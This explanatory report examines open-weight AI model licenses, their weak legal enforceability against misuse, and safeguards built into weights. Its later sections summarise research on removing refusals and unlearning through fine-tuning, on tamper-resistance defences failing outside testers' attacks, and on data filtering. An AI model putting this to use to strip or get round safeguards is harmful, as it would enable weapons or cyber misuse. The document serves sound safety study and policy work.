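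This reading doesn't explain the size of the threshold well. If Z.ai mainly wanted a share of hosting revenue, it could have kept Moonshot's $20 million limit, which covers far more companies. Z.ai instead set a limit 500 times higher, giving up any claim on the mid-sized providers that host many open-weight models. The clause therefore makes more sense as leverage over a few very large cloud companies than as a general source of revenue. It could also be a real safety check that happens to give Z.ai leverage. Published criteria would make the safety explanation more convincing, particularly if a cloud company that met them could pass without paying Z.ai or accepting other business terms.

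### Attribution

Attribution clauses require a company to tell people which model it uses. Moonshot's clause for K2 and K3 applies to products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. MiniMax copied the clause for its M2 model, with slightly different thresholds. Meta requires products that use Muse Spark Open to display "Built with Muse," just as it required "Built with Llama" for its Llama models.

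These clauses can be hard to apply. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, a 2025 post to an OSI mailing list, Duan asked whether K2 is "used for" a product if a company only uses it to clean training data for a different model. Duan also asked how to count monthly users when the license lets people pass the model on to others with their own users. Sources disagree on how to classify the license. The entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* in ScanCode LicenseDB, a reference database of license texts, puts it in the "Permissive" category, while RedMonk says it is not open source, despite the MIT name.

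Attribution requirements mainly bring the developer publicity. They could have a small safety benefit if researchers found a dangerous flaw in a model and customers needed to know which products used it. But that depends on honest companies complying, and Lambert says almost no one does. A scammer running a fake customer service line has no reason to name the model behind it.

### Forbidden uses

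Use restrictions are the only clauses in these licenses that directly address what people do with a model. Muse Spark Open's license requires every user to accept an acceptable use policy, and the Llama licenses had one too. Brand and Lambert report that MiniMax's M3 license also prohibits certain uses. Unlike revenue limits, these restrictions apply to students as well as large companies.

Tencent's Hunyuan license forbids using the model to make automated, high-stakes decisions about people in areas such as medicine, credit, employment, housing and law enforcement. It also forbids using the model to practice law or medicine without a professional license. The first ban could deter an insurer that wants to let Hunyuan reject claims without human review. That use may be legal in some places, but the insurer has a reputation to protect and lawyers who read licenses. A ban on fraud is less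 likely to make a difference, since people who commit fraud already risk prison.

The GLM-5.3 license contains no such list. It explicitly allows fine-tuning and derivatives, and its one added condition applies only to large hosting businesses. Training away GLM-5.3's refusals and publishing the result therefore does not violate the license. Nobel and colleagues thought that doing the same with Llama to produce badLlama, a version without its safeguards, probably violated Meta's license.

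### Outputs and derivative models

Some licenses also restrict how people use the text a model produces. Meta's original Llama 2 license, from 2023, forbade people to use the model's output "to improve any other large language model." Beginning with Llama 3.1, Meta allowed this but required the new model's name to start with "Llama." Tencent's Hunyuan license forbids using output to improve any other AI model. Mistral's Non-Production License, by contrast, states that outputs do not count as derivatives.

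Muse Spark Open's restrictions apply to its outputs as well as to derivative models, according to Lambert, which makes it unclear whether people can safely use the model to create training data. For example, a company might ask Muse Spark Open to write ten thousand programming exercises, train a small tutoring model on them and sell it. Although the tutoring model would contain none of Meta's weights, the company may have to display "Built with Muse," follow Meta's acceptable use policy and, if it earns enough, ask Meta for a license.

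Hosting providers can also restrict how outputs are used. Databricks, a data platform that offers Kimi models, prohibits customers from using the models or their outputs to build a product or AI system that competes with the Kimi models. This restriction is in the customer's contract with Databricks, so a company that wants to use K3's outputs has to check its provider's terms as well as Moonshot's license.

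RedMonk describes restrictions on training and distillation as a defense against competitors. These restrictions bind other AI developers and could in theory stop someone from copying a dangerous skill into a model without safeguards. But a person who has the weights can usually remove the safeguards from the original model, which is easier than training a new one.

Developers also need their terms to follow a model as people copy and change it. The first Responsible AI Licenses, such as BLOOM's, tried to ensure this by requiring anyone who shared the model or a modified version to pass on the list of forbidden uses. For example, if a university got BLOOM from BigScience and gave a hospital a fine-tuned version, the hospital was supposed to receive the same list.

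The K3 and GLM-5.3 licenses pass on much less. Their hosting conditions cover derivative works, so a large cloud company can't avoid the GLM-5.3 review by selling a fine-tuned version. Neither license has a list of harmful uses to pass on. The developers also differ in whether people must accept terms before downloading a model. Mixpeek lists Muse Spark Open as gated in this way on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face's record for *GLM-5.3* (2026) shows no such step.

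### Four users under two licenses

The table shows how the GLM-5.3 and Muse Spark Open licenses apply to four invented users. The first host sells access to models and is not owned by a larger company. Its revenue of $50 million a year is about $4.2 million a month.

| User | GLM-5.3 | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|
| A student who runs the model at home | May use, change and share it, keeping the license notice. | May use it for free but must follow the acceptable use policy. A published app must display "Built with Muse." |
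| A criminal group with its own computers | Breaks no special condition, since the license bans no particular use. Its crimes remain illegal. | Breaks the license if the acceptable use policy forbids what it does. The downloaded model works as before. |
| A host that earns $50 million a year | Needs no review. May sell access and let customers fine-tune the model. | Needs no separate license, but must display the name and follow the acceptable use policy. |
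| A cloud company above $10 billion a year that sells access to models | Must pass Z.ai's security review before any commercial use. | Needs a separate license from Meta. |

The cloud company must do the most to comply with both licenses, even if it checks its customers carefully. The criminal group must do the least under GLM-5.3's license, because it neither sells access to the model nor comes near the revenue limit. Muse Spark Open's license does prohibit some of what such a group might want to do, but the same prohibition applies to the student, who is more likely to obey it.

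The $50 million host would be well above Moonshot's limit for K3 and would need a separate agreement before using the model commercially, unless one of the exceptions applied. But it could offer GLM-5.3 without asking permission, even though that model's developer was worried enough about cyberattacks to delay releasing the weights.

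## Can a license prevent misuse once anyone can download the weights?

A license can discourage misuse by companies that have something to lose, but it can't stop a person who has the weights and is willing to break the terms. Publishing the weights makes nearly every step of enforcing the license against that person harder. The developer needs a valid legal right, and the user must have seen and accepted the terms, even if the copy came from someone else. The developer then has to discover the breach, identify the user, bring them before a court and win a useful remedy.

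### Copyright licenses and contracts

Copyright binds everyone, including people who have never dealt with the owner, while a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Copying a protected work without permission is infringement. A copyright license grants that permission, and the owner can attach conditions to it.

Suppose a developer forbids people to use its model for fraud, and a stranger downloads a copy from someone else's website, where no terms appear. If the developer owns copyright in the weights, the stranger needs its permission, which comes on the condition that the model not be used for fraud. If nobody owns copyright in the weights, the stranger needs no permission and hasn't agreed to the developer's terms.

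Copyright would not make every term enforceable either. US courts distinguish conditions, which limit the permission itself, from covenants, which are only promises. As Henderson and Lemley (2024) explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, an owner can sue for infringement only over limits directly connected to the rights copyright grants, such as copying and distribution. A duty to keep the license text with every copy has that connection, but a ban on fraud probably doesn't, because sending a fraudulent email doesn't copy the model.

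### Does anyone own copyright in model weights?

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think that US copyright probably doesn't cover weights. Their main reason is that copyright protects only what a human author creates. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared a person who prompts an image generator to a client who instructs an artist. The person describes the picture, but the machine determines how the instructions are carried out. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training, where the developer chooses the data and the method but an automated process sets the billions of numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect instructions for a calculation.

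Weights have a weaker claim to copyright than object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, which courts protect even though hardly anyone can read it. Object code contains the programmer's expression because it comes from a program that a human wrote, while weights have no human-written original. A developer could point to example conversations that its staff wrote for training, but its copyright in those would extend to the weights only if the two were substantially similar, which they rarely are.

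The other arguments for ownership look no stronger. US law doesn't protect a database just because it was expensive to collect, and gathering most of the public internet involves little creative selection. Copyright can cover the software that runs a model, but users can run the same weights with different software. A developer could also claim that its model stores copies of text the developer owns. That claim would help the authors and newspapers suing AI companies on the theory that models store their text, so few developers will want to make it in court.

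Developers may have a better claim in Europe, where the law gives database makers a separate right protecting their investment. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) suggests that weights might qualify as a database of numbers. This seems doubtful, since a single weight is useless without the others. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that no precedent in the United States has settled whether copyright protects weights. A developer that sued over its license would therefore have to win an argument about copyright before the court considered the misuse.

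### Can a contract do the job instead?

US contract law is mostly state law, and federal copyright law overrides state claims that amount to copyright claims. Lawyers call this preemption, and courts disagree about when it applies to contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one federal appeals court held that an ordinary contract survives because it binds only the people who agreed to it. In 2022, another ruled against the lyrics website Genius, which had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court found that it was trying to control copying by contract. A developer that tries to stop people from copying weights would be in much the same position if it doesn't own a copyright in them.

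A ban on harmful use has better prospects because it concerns what people do with a model rather than whether they copy it. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to uphold narrow bans, such as a ban on impersonating real people, more often than bans on building a competing model. They also suspect that developers will enforce the commercial terms long before the safety terms. If both predictions are right, developers will be less likely to sue over harmful use, even though courts would be more likely to side with them.

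Laws against hacking don't make up for the limits of a license. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't violate the federal computer crime statute merely by misusing something they may lawfully access. Henderson and Lemley think this ruling would protect a person who trains away a downloaded model's refusals, since the developer has already handed over the entire model. In 2024, the Copyright Office took a similar view of the law against breaking digital locks.

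### Why a link to a policy may not bind anyone

To enforce a license as a contract, a developer has to show that the user agreed to it. US courts usually hold people to terms they accepted by clicking a button. They often enforce terms behind a prominent link too, but they are skeptical when a user could easily have missed the link. In 2014, for example, a federal appeals court refused to hold a Barnes & Noble customer to terms that the retailer had merely linked to on its website. A gated download like Muse Spark Open's, which makes the user accept the license first, gives the developer much better evidence of agreement than a link does.

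Most of the popular models on Hugging Face have no acceptable use policy. Chae and colleagues examined the site's 500 most-downloaded models as of January 11, 2026. They recorded each model's license, checked for an acceptable use policy, and searched the model card (the page that describes the model) for safety-related terms. Nearly all the models had a card, and 85.0% had an explicit license, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. For 17.8% of the models, the policy was part of a custom license such as Llama's. The remaining 3.4% were Google's Gemma models, which had a separate policy. Permissive licenses covered 61.4% of the sample, and Apache 2.0 alone accounted for 223 models. Because the sample was selected by downloads, it shows what people use rather than what frontier developers do.

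A separate policy can also contradict the license. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample and mostly carried Apache 2.0. Alibaba had published a usage policy for them on its website, but Chae and colleagues left it out of their count because neither the model cards nor the licenses mentioned it. Someone could download a Qwen model and read all its files without learning that the policy existed.

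A user who finds the acceptable use policy still might not be legally bound by it. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use the material, doesn't require users to accept further terms, and lists all the conditions for redistribution. A developer that releases a model under Apache 2.0 and posts a list of forbidden uses elsewhere contradicts the license, and Chae and colleagues argue that the license will often prevail. They recommend rewriting Apache 2.0 for models and attaching the acceptable use policy as an exhibit. That would remove the contradiction, but the license would no longer meet OSI's definition of open source.

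### How quickly restrictions disappear from derivative models

If a researcher accepts a developer's terms, fine-tunes the model and posts the result without those terms, the developer may have a contract claim against the researcher, but a stranger who downloads the new version has not agreed to them. Licenses that require users to pass the terms on are meant to prevent this, but they work only if everyone who redistributes the model complies.

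*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that happens. The team collected the records of 2.14 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and traced about 1.03 million links from models to the models they were made from. They then used a program to search the license text for bans on harmful uses. In a test on 200 licenses labeled by a human annotator and a language model, 96% of the licenses the program flagged contained such bans, and it caught 91% of those that had them. The team identified 1,916 original models with restrictions and followed their 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of fine-tuning, merging, quantization and similar changes.

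The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps, falling to about one in eight after four steps on the fitted curve. Xu and colleagues also checked whether an outsider could tell from public evidence if restrictions applied. This was possible for 38% of models one step from the original. The share rose above half at some of the next few steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. The researchers call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because beyond it at least 80% of models lack enough evidence to decide whether restrictions apply.

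Much of the loss came from people who stated no license, and few seem to have swapped a restrictive license for a permissive one on purpose. When someone merged a restricted model with an unrestricted one, the result carried a permissive license 6.6% of the time, compared with 4.5% when all the parent models were restricted.

License terms persist better in software packages. Xu and colleagues ran a similar test on PyPI, the main repository for Python software, starting with packages under a strict license that requires derivatives to use the same terms. Their score for license restrictiveness fell from 1.00 to 0.42 after two steps, then roughly leveled off. A Python package lists the other packages it needs, so anyone can trace it back to the original license. A fine-tuned model contains the original weights in altered form, and nothing in them identifies the license they came with.

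Hugging Face could fix part of this. In simulations, a rule that unlabeled models inherit their parents' terms did not move the horizon when the platform applied it to fewer than half of them, because in many families the original model had no stated license to inherit. Requiring every model to declare its terms, with "restricted" as the default, worked better. When the platform enforced this for three quarters of unlabeled models, the horizon moved from seven steps to about twenty on average.

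The study measured only visible evidence of license terms. A missing notice doesn't cancel those terms, which may be unenforceable even when the notice is present. Frontier models may also have fewer generations of derivatives, because few people can afford to retrain them. But the results weaken any claim that depends on notice, since someone who used a fifth-generation copy with no license file can honestly say that no terms came with it. The problem also extends beyond bans on harmful use. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* reports that in the February 2026 audit of permissively licensed models by Jewitt and colleagues, attribution of the original model reached the final application in only 5.75% of cases.

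### Finding the violator and winning something

A developer can search Hugging Face for altered versions of its model, but it can't see what a private copy produces or tell from a phishing email which model wrote it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models acknowledges this problem. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the code encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on their models.

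Even when a developer learns of a breach, it may know the violator only by an anonymous account name. Sometimes it will know who is responsible but have no way to enforce the license against them. For example, a foreign army's laboratory might publish a paper about the model it adapted, but no court that would hear the developer's claim could make the army stop using the model.

The developer may also gain little by winning a lawsuit. Ending a fraudster's license has no practical effect if the fraudster keeps running the model. Contract damages normally compensate the developer for its own losses, and Meta loses almost nothing when a stranger uses Llama to cheat a pensioner out of her savings. The pensioner loses far more, but she isn't a party to the license. A court order to stop is more useful, at least against a company with an office, customers and a bank account.

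### What developers have done about breaches

Meta made the best-known attempt at enforcement in March 2023, when it sent takedown requests to unofficial repositories hosting its first Llama model. Henderson and Lemley recount that Meta eventually gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the requests. The takedown procedure applies to copyright infringement, so Meta was relying on a copyright that Henderson and Lemley doubt it had.

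As of late 2024, no developer was known to have gone to court to enforce a license's ban on harmful use. The licenses of the Stable Diffusion image models prohibit harassment and exploitation, yet people used open models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and no developer sued them. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that provided such images. That case relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so it didn't need a model license.

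More recent disputes have mostly been about credit. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* lists two from March 2026. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 feature on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without attribution, and nobody had sued over it by the end of that month. Whether Cursor broke Moonshot's terms depends on its size and on any separate agreement between the companies. The Japanese company Rakuten released a model built on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the MIT license file from the repository. Keeping that notice is practically the MIT license's only requirement. Rakuten faced a public backlash even without a court case.

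Lambert expects many companies to ignore Muse Spark Open's license and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. Developers have two reasons besides cost not to sue. Most of them trained their models on material from websites whose terms forbade it, so a ruling that made such terms easy to enforce could be used against them. Losing a case would also show publicly that the license was weak.

### The case for restrictive terms anyway

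Companies often obey terms that a court might not enforce. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, says that the license is the first legal issue for many organizations considering an open-weight model, ahead of copyright and regulation. A bank whose lawyers find a ban on automated credit decisions in the license will probably choose another model rather than go to court over whether copyright protects the weights. Henderson and Lemley accept that restrictive terms can influence corporate users, and cite research in which people felt bound by contracts even when the law would not enforce them.

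Government agencies also have lawyers who read license terms. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run gpt-oss on isolated classified networks with no usage policy to negotiate. If OpenAI had attached a list of forbidden uses to the model, an agency's lawyers would have had to consider it, even though OpenAI might not have won a lawsuit over it.

Large hosting providers sell their services publicly and are easy to identify and sue. They are also the companies most likely to sign a separate agreement with the developer, which would remove several of the weaknesses described above. A signature shows clearly that the host agreed, the terms can include inspections and fixed penalties, and the developer's claim depends much less on copyright in the weights. In 2024, a federal judge in California rejected claims by the social network X against a company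 that had collected its public data. In doing so, he distinguished X's mass terms of use from a negotiated contract between two sophisticated companies.

Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a dispute over a contract of this kind. The legal publisher Fastcase licensed its database to a company called Alexi for a limited purpose, and alleges that Alexi broke the agreement by using the data to train and run a competing product. Alexi reportedly denied any breach. Whoever is right, Fastcase knows whom to sue and what that company agreed to. A model developer knows neither when a host never signs a contract, and must rely on the public license.

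Governments could regulate hosts directly, without relying on licenses. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes making commercial distributors of open-weight models legally responsible for foreseeable harms. California's AI Transparency Act combines legislation with licensing. Developers covered by the act must require licensees to preserve a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated, and must revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed that ability. The act also requires the licensee to stop using the system. This adds legal force that the license alone may lack, although the developer still has to learn about the breach.

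Websites that share models can act against misuse without going to court. Chae and colleagues suggest that these websites remove or restrict models repeatedly linked to misuse, and require people to acknowledge safety information before downloading. A published ban gives the website a rule to apply and users something specific to report. Removing a model won't recall existing copies, as Meta learned in 2023, but a casual user who can't find an altered model in a search may not look further.

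License terms can also help to assign blame. The essay *Responsibility follows control* argues that control shows who could still have changed the outcome. A developer controls testing and the decision to release, a repository controls its security checks, and a company that builds a product controls which actions need human approval. If an insurer uses a model to reject claims automatically despite a warning in the license, the insurer can hardly call the problem unforeseeable.

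But a developer can also use the license to deflect blame for its decision to publish the weights. In 2024 a US agency asked whether open models could harm fairness in areas such as health care and criminal justice. Meta replied in part that Llama 2's acceptable use policy prohibited certain high-risk uses. A prohibition doesn't show that anyone obeyed it, and Henderson and Lemley warn policymakers not to treat such terms as an enforcement mechanism.

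Restrictive terms can deter useful work too. Llama 3.2's terms prohibited users from intentionally circumventing its safety measures and made no exception for good-faith research. This may discourage a university researcher from measuring how easily people can remove a model's refusals, even though a criminal is unlikely to read the terms.

### How much misuse could a license prevent?

Whether a license can prevent misuse depends on who misuses the model and how they get access to it. The example below splits 100 incidents of misuse among firms that generally comply with licenses, careless users and determined attackers. The numbers are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

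| Who causes the misuse | Incidents without a license | Reduction from the license | Incidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant firms | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Careless users | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| Determined attackers | 60 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 14% | 14 |

The license works very well on compliant firms, but they cause so little of the misuse that even perfect compliance from them would raise the number of incidents prevented only from 14 to 16. The table also counts all incidents equally. If the determined attackers cause the worst ones, such as shutting down a hospital's computers, the license reduces total harm by less than 14%.

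The license prevents more misuse if most of it passes through hosting providers. Suppose 70 of the 100 incidents do, and the license requires hosts to check their customers and monitor for abuse. If those measures stop half of the 70, they prevent 35 incidents. If the other 30 follow the same pattern as the table, the license would prevent about 4 of them, for a total of about 39. The hosts' measures work even against determined attackers, because a host can close an account whether or not its owner cares about the license.

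Some people whom hosts turn away will download the weights instead. If 14 of the 35 blocked incidents happen anyway on private copies, the number of incidents the license prevents falls from 39 to 25. That number should also exclude incidents blocked by checks that the hosts would have made without the license. If they would have made all of them anyway, to protect their reputations or comply with the law, the license prevents only the 4 incidents outside their services.

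The larger figures therefore hold only if a license makes hosts adopt safeguards they would otherwise skip. K3's license requires no such safeguards, and Z.ai's review for GLM-5.3 covers only the largest hosts.

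## Can safeguards be built into the weights themselves?

Developers can build safeguards into a model's weights, but most of these have failed quickly when someone retrained the model. The most durable method so far is to leave hazardous material out of the training data. Researchers have shown that this works for some biological knowledge in small models. Filtering the data doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user puts in the prompt, and it may not suit skills such as hacking, which overlap heavily with useful ones.

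### Why the protection has to travel with the model

Some developers publish separate filter programs, including Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, to run beside their open-weight models. A school that builds a homework assistant can run one to get some of the protection of a hosted service, but a person who wants dangerous answers can leave the filter out. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call such filters very valuable to release alongside a model but trivial to disable.

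Marks that identify text or images as AI-generated have the same weakness. Tse and colleagues point out that a private copy can run without the software that adds them, and that fine-tuning can remove marks built into the weights.

The developer can therefore count only on protections inside the weights, and those aren't permanent either. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make removal as burdensome as possible. Researchers often measure this burden in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after a small batch of examples. Removing a safeguard that lasts 10,000 steps takes more computing time and usually much more data than removing one that fails after 50, which costs an attacker almost nothing.

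| Protection | What the developer does | What happens to the dangerous knowledge | How long it has lasted in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Trains the finished model to decline dangerous requests | It stays in the weights. | A few harmful examples can undo it. |
| Unlearning | Trains the finished model to do badly on a hazardous subject | Much of it stays, in a form the model can't easily use. | Fewer than 100 examples have reversed it. |
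| Tamper-resistant training | Rehearses attacks during training so that the model withstands them better | Much of it stays, but is meant to be harder to recover. | Several hundred steps at best, when outsiders run the test |
| Data filtering | Removes hazardous documents before training | The model never learns most of it. | Up to 10,000 steps, in tests by the researchers who built the filter |

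### Refusal training and the safety gap

In refusal training, the developer trains a model on many dangerous requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests. This changes how the model responds but has little effect on what it knows. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately and defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them.

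The team estimated dangerous ability by multiplying a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge by the share of openly dangerous requests it answered. The test questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. As released, these models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. Without safeguards, they answered up to 95%, and their accuracy on the test hardly changed.

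The gap grows with size because refusal training hides more knowledge in a larger model. Suppose a small model scores 55% on the test, a large one scores 85%, and both answer 4% of dangerous requests. Multiplying each model's score by its answer rate gives a dangerous ability of 0.022 for the small model and 0.034 for the large one. If both answer 90% once the safeguards are removed, these figures rise to 0.495 and 0.765, so the gap is 0.473 for the small model and 0.731 for the large one. A developer that tests only the version it plans to publish would see almost no difference between the two models.

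Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, but they tested only these two families, both with ordinary safety training. The measure is rough. Guessing gets a quarter of the questions right on a four-choice test, so even a model that knows nothing would score above zero. The calculation also assumes that a model answers dangerous requests as accurately as harmless test questions. The increase in scores with model size is more informative than any single score, and it is a reason to be particularly cautious about frontier models, which are usually large.

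Later work confirmed that refusals are easy to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with up to about 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how willing, specific and convincing they were. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, since an incoherent model is little use to a criminal. For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. In preliminary tests, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as smaller ones.

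### Removing knowledge after training

Developers use unlearning to try to remove a trained model's knowledge of a chosen subject. In one version, called circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal calculations, while its calculations on other text stay the same. The model then performs poorly on the hazardous subject even when it doesn't refuse to answer.

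This resembles forgetting, but the knowledge can usually be recovered. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. That is far too few to teach a model a scientific field, so the fine-tuning must mostly have restored access to what it had already learned. Even an honest user can undo the protection by accident. When researchers took models protected by circuit breaking and fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia text, the hazardous knowledge soon came back.

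Unlearning can still make a downloaded model safer for people who use it without modifying it. But it may remove useful abilities along with dangerous ones, since vaccine researchers and weapon makers need some of the same biology.

### How researchers overstated tamper resistance

In August 2024, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced TAR, a method for making safeguards last longer. TAR simulates attacks on the model during training and adjusts the weights to make those attacks less effective. Its developers called it the first method to withstand their red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a safeguard) and concluded that progress on the problem was "tractable."

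Later that year, Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and a similar defense called RepNoise. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, Qi's team found that small differences in training settings could be enough to remove safeguards meant to resist tampering. The original tests had shown only that TAR withstood particular attacks, not that it would withstand an attacker who was free to try others.

TAR also made the model less useful. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 released by TAR's developers. Its worst harmfulness score after tampering was 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's, but it scored only about 0.18 on the general knowledge test, while the ordinary version scored about 0.45. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

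The team then applied seven defenses, including TAR, to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model's abilities. Some did better against a weak attack that used few steps and very little harmful data. On one model, a carefully tuned defense called Booster cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every version the team tried scored at least 0.82. Such training might protect a company that fine-tunes on data containing a few bad examples, but it offers little protection against a determined attacker.

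Casper and colleagues find that, across the field, developers often report that their defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but the best defenses last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. A team testing its own defense can try only the attacks it thinks of, while an attacker needs just one that the team missed. Developers' own results are therefore best read as an upper limit on how long a defense will last.

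### What "Deep Ignorance" tested

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed hazardous material before training began. The team, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The team trained some models on the full text and others on a version without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

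The full filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms such as "pathogen," using a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. In the second stage, a small AI classifier separated the remaining documents about hazardous subjects from those about ordinary biology. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training required.

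The researchers compared a strong filter with a weaker one. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged, 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The weaker filter worked the same way in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed only 4.96%.

The researchers used a public test called WMDP-Bio, which measures related but harmless knowledge, to avoid working with real weapon instructions. A model could get 46% of the original questions right by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, yet they showed no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge,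 common sense and reading comprehension.

The filtered models also resisted learning hazardous biology when the team fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. By the team's comparison, filtering was more than ten times as durable as the best protections added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which undid circuit breaking, had no effect on what the filtered models knew about hazardous biology. A filtered model has little hidden knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to teach it the subject.

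### How much would it cost to teach the model again?

O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 retraining steps "is not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Their retraining runs took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Frontier models are much larger and therefore more expensive to retrain, and Tse and colleagues argue that this concentrates the danger among attackers with substantial resources. But any of these attackers could publish the retrained model for others to use.

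Good data may be a greater obstacle than computing power. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they covered only harmless stand-ins. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting the material to retrain a filtered model could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. A group that could already gather and check such material would also need the model less. This argument is plausible, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how good the material must be for retraining to succeed.

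### When the dangerous information is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, each based on the summary of a scientific paper, and asked them with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the summary, because they had learned enough general biology and reading comprehension to find the answer in it.

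Circuit breaking was better than filtering at preventing the model from using hazardous information supplied by the user, because it interfered with how the model handled the subject, even in supplied text. Adding it to a filtered model also made the model more resistant to several other attacks. But no combination the team tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology documents to the training data. This did not clearly help and often improved the model's scores on the hazardous subject, perhaps because the documents still made it more familiar with biology.

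How much this weakness matters depends on what a user needs from the model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little by repeating information a person can find with a search engine. That is true for a single fact in a single paper, but a more capable model might search hundreds of papers, recognize which results matter and combine them into a plan, which a novice could not do alone. A model with no background in the subject might be worse at this, just as human novices are worse than experts at searching technical literature. Casper and colleagues know of no study that has tested this in large models.

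### Which dangers can filtering address?

Filtering seems to work better on specialized knowledge than on general behavior. Models that other researchers trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text did not consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that detailed scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of their sources. A model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or willing to help with a crime, and it can learn these behaviors from many kinds of text.

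Filtering training data has had mixed results even for scientific knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out whole fields has lasted better than filtering out narrow topics. They also cite a test in which the filtering for OpenAI's gpt-oss models was ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders can't easily tell why some filters worked and others didn't.

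Knowledge useful for cyberattacks is probably harder to filter out than dangerous biological knowledge. A programmer who repairs a security flaw needs to understand how an attacker could exploit it, and much of this understanding comes from ordinary programming. A filter that removed it could make the model worse at writing secure software, one of the main things customers want from it. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights over cybersecurity rather than biology, so success in filtering biological text is weak evidence that a filter could have solved Z.ai's problem.

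It is also uncertain how well filtering would work on larger models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in "Deep Ignorance," which were also weaker than other models of their own size. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. A large model might work out a dangerous method from harmless documents that no filter would remove. Filters must work in many languages, since a document removed in English could remain in Russian or Chinese. The developer may discover a mistake only after a long and expensive training run, and might have to start again to correct it.

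### The state of the field in 2026

The best-known expert assessments of 2026 favor filtering training data but don't treat it as a solution. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) repeats the finding that filtering can be ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defenses added after training, and warns that it may also reduce useful abilities. The report lists the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open-weight models as a key evidence gap. In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) called data curation and filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release."

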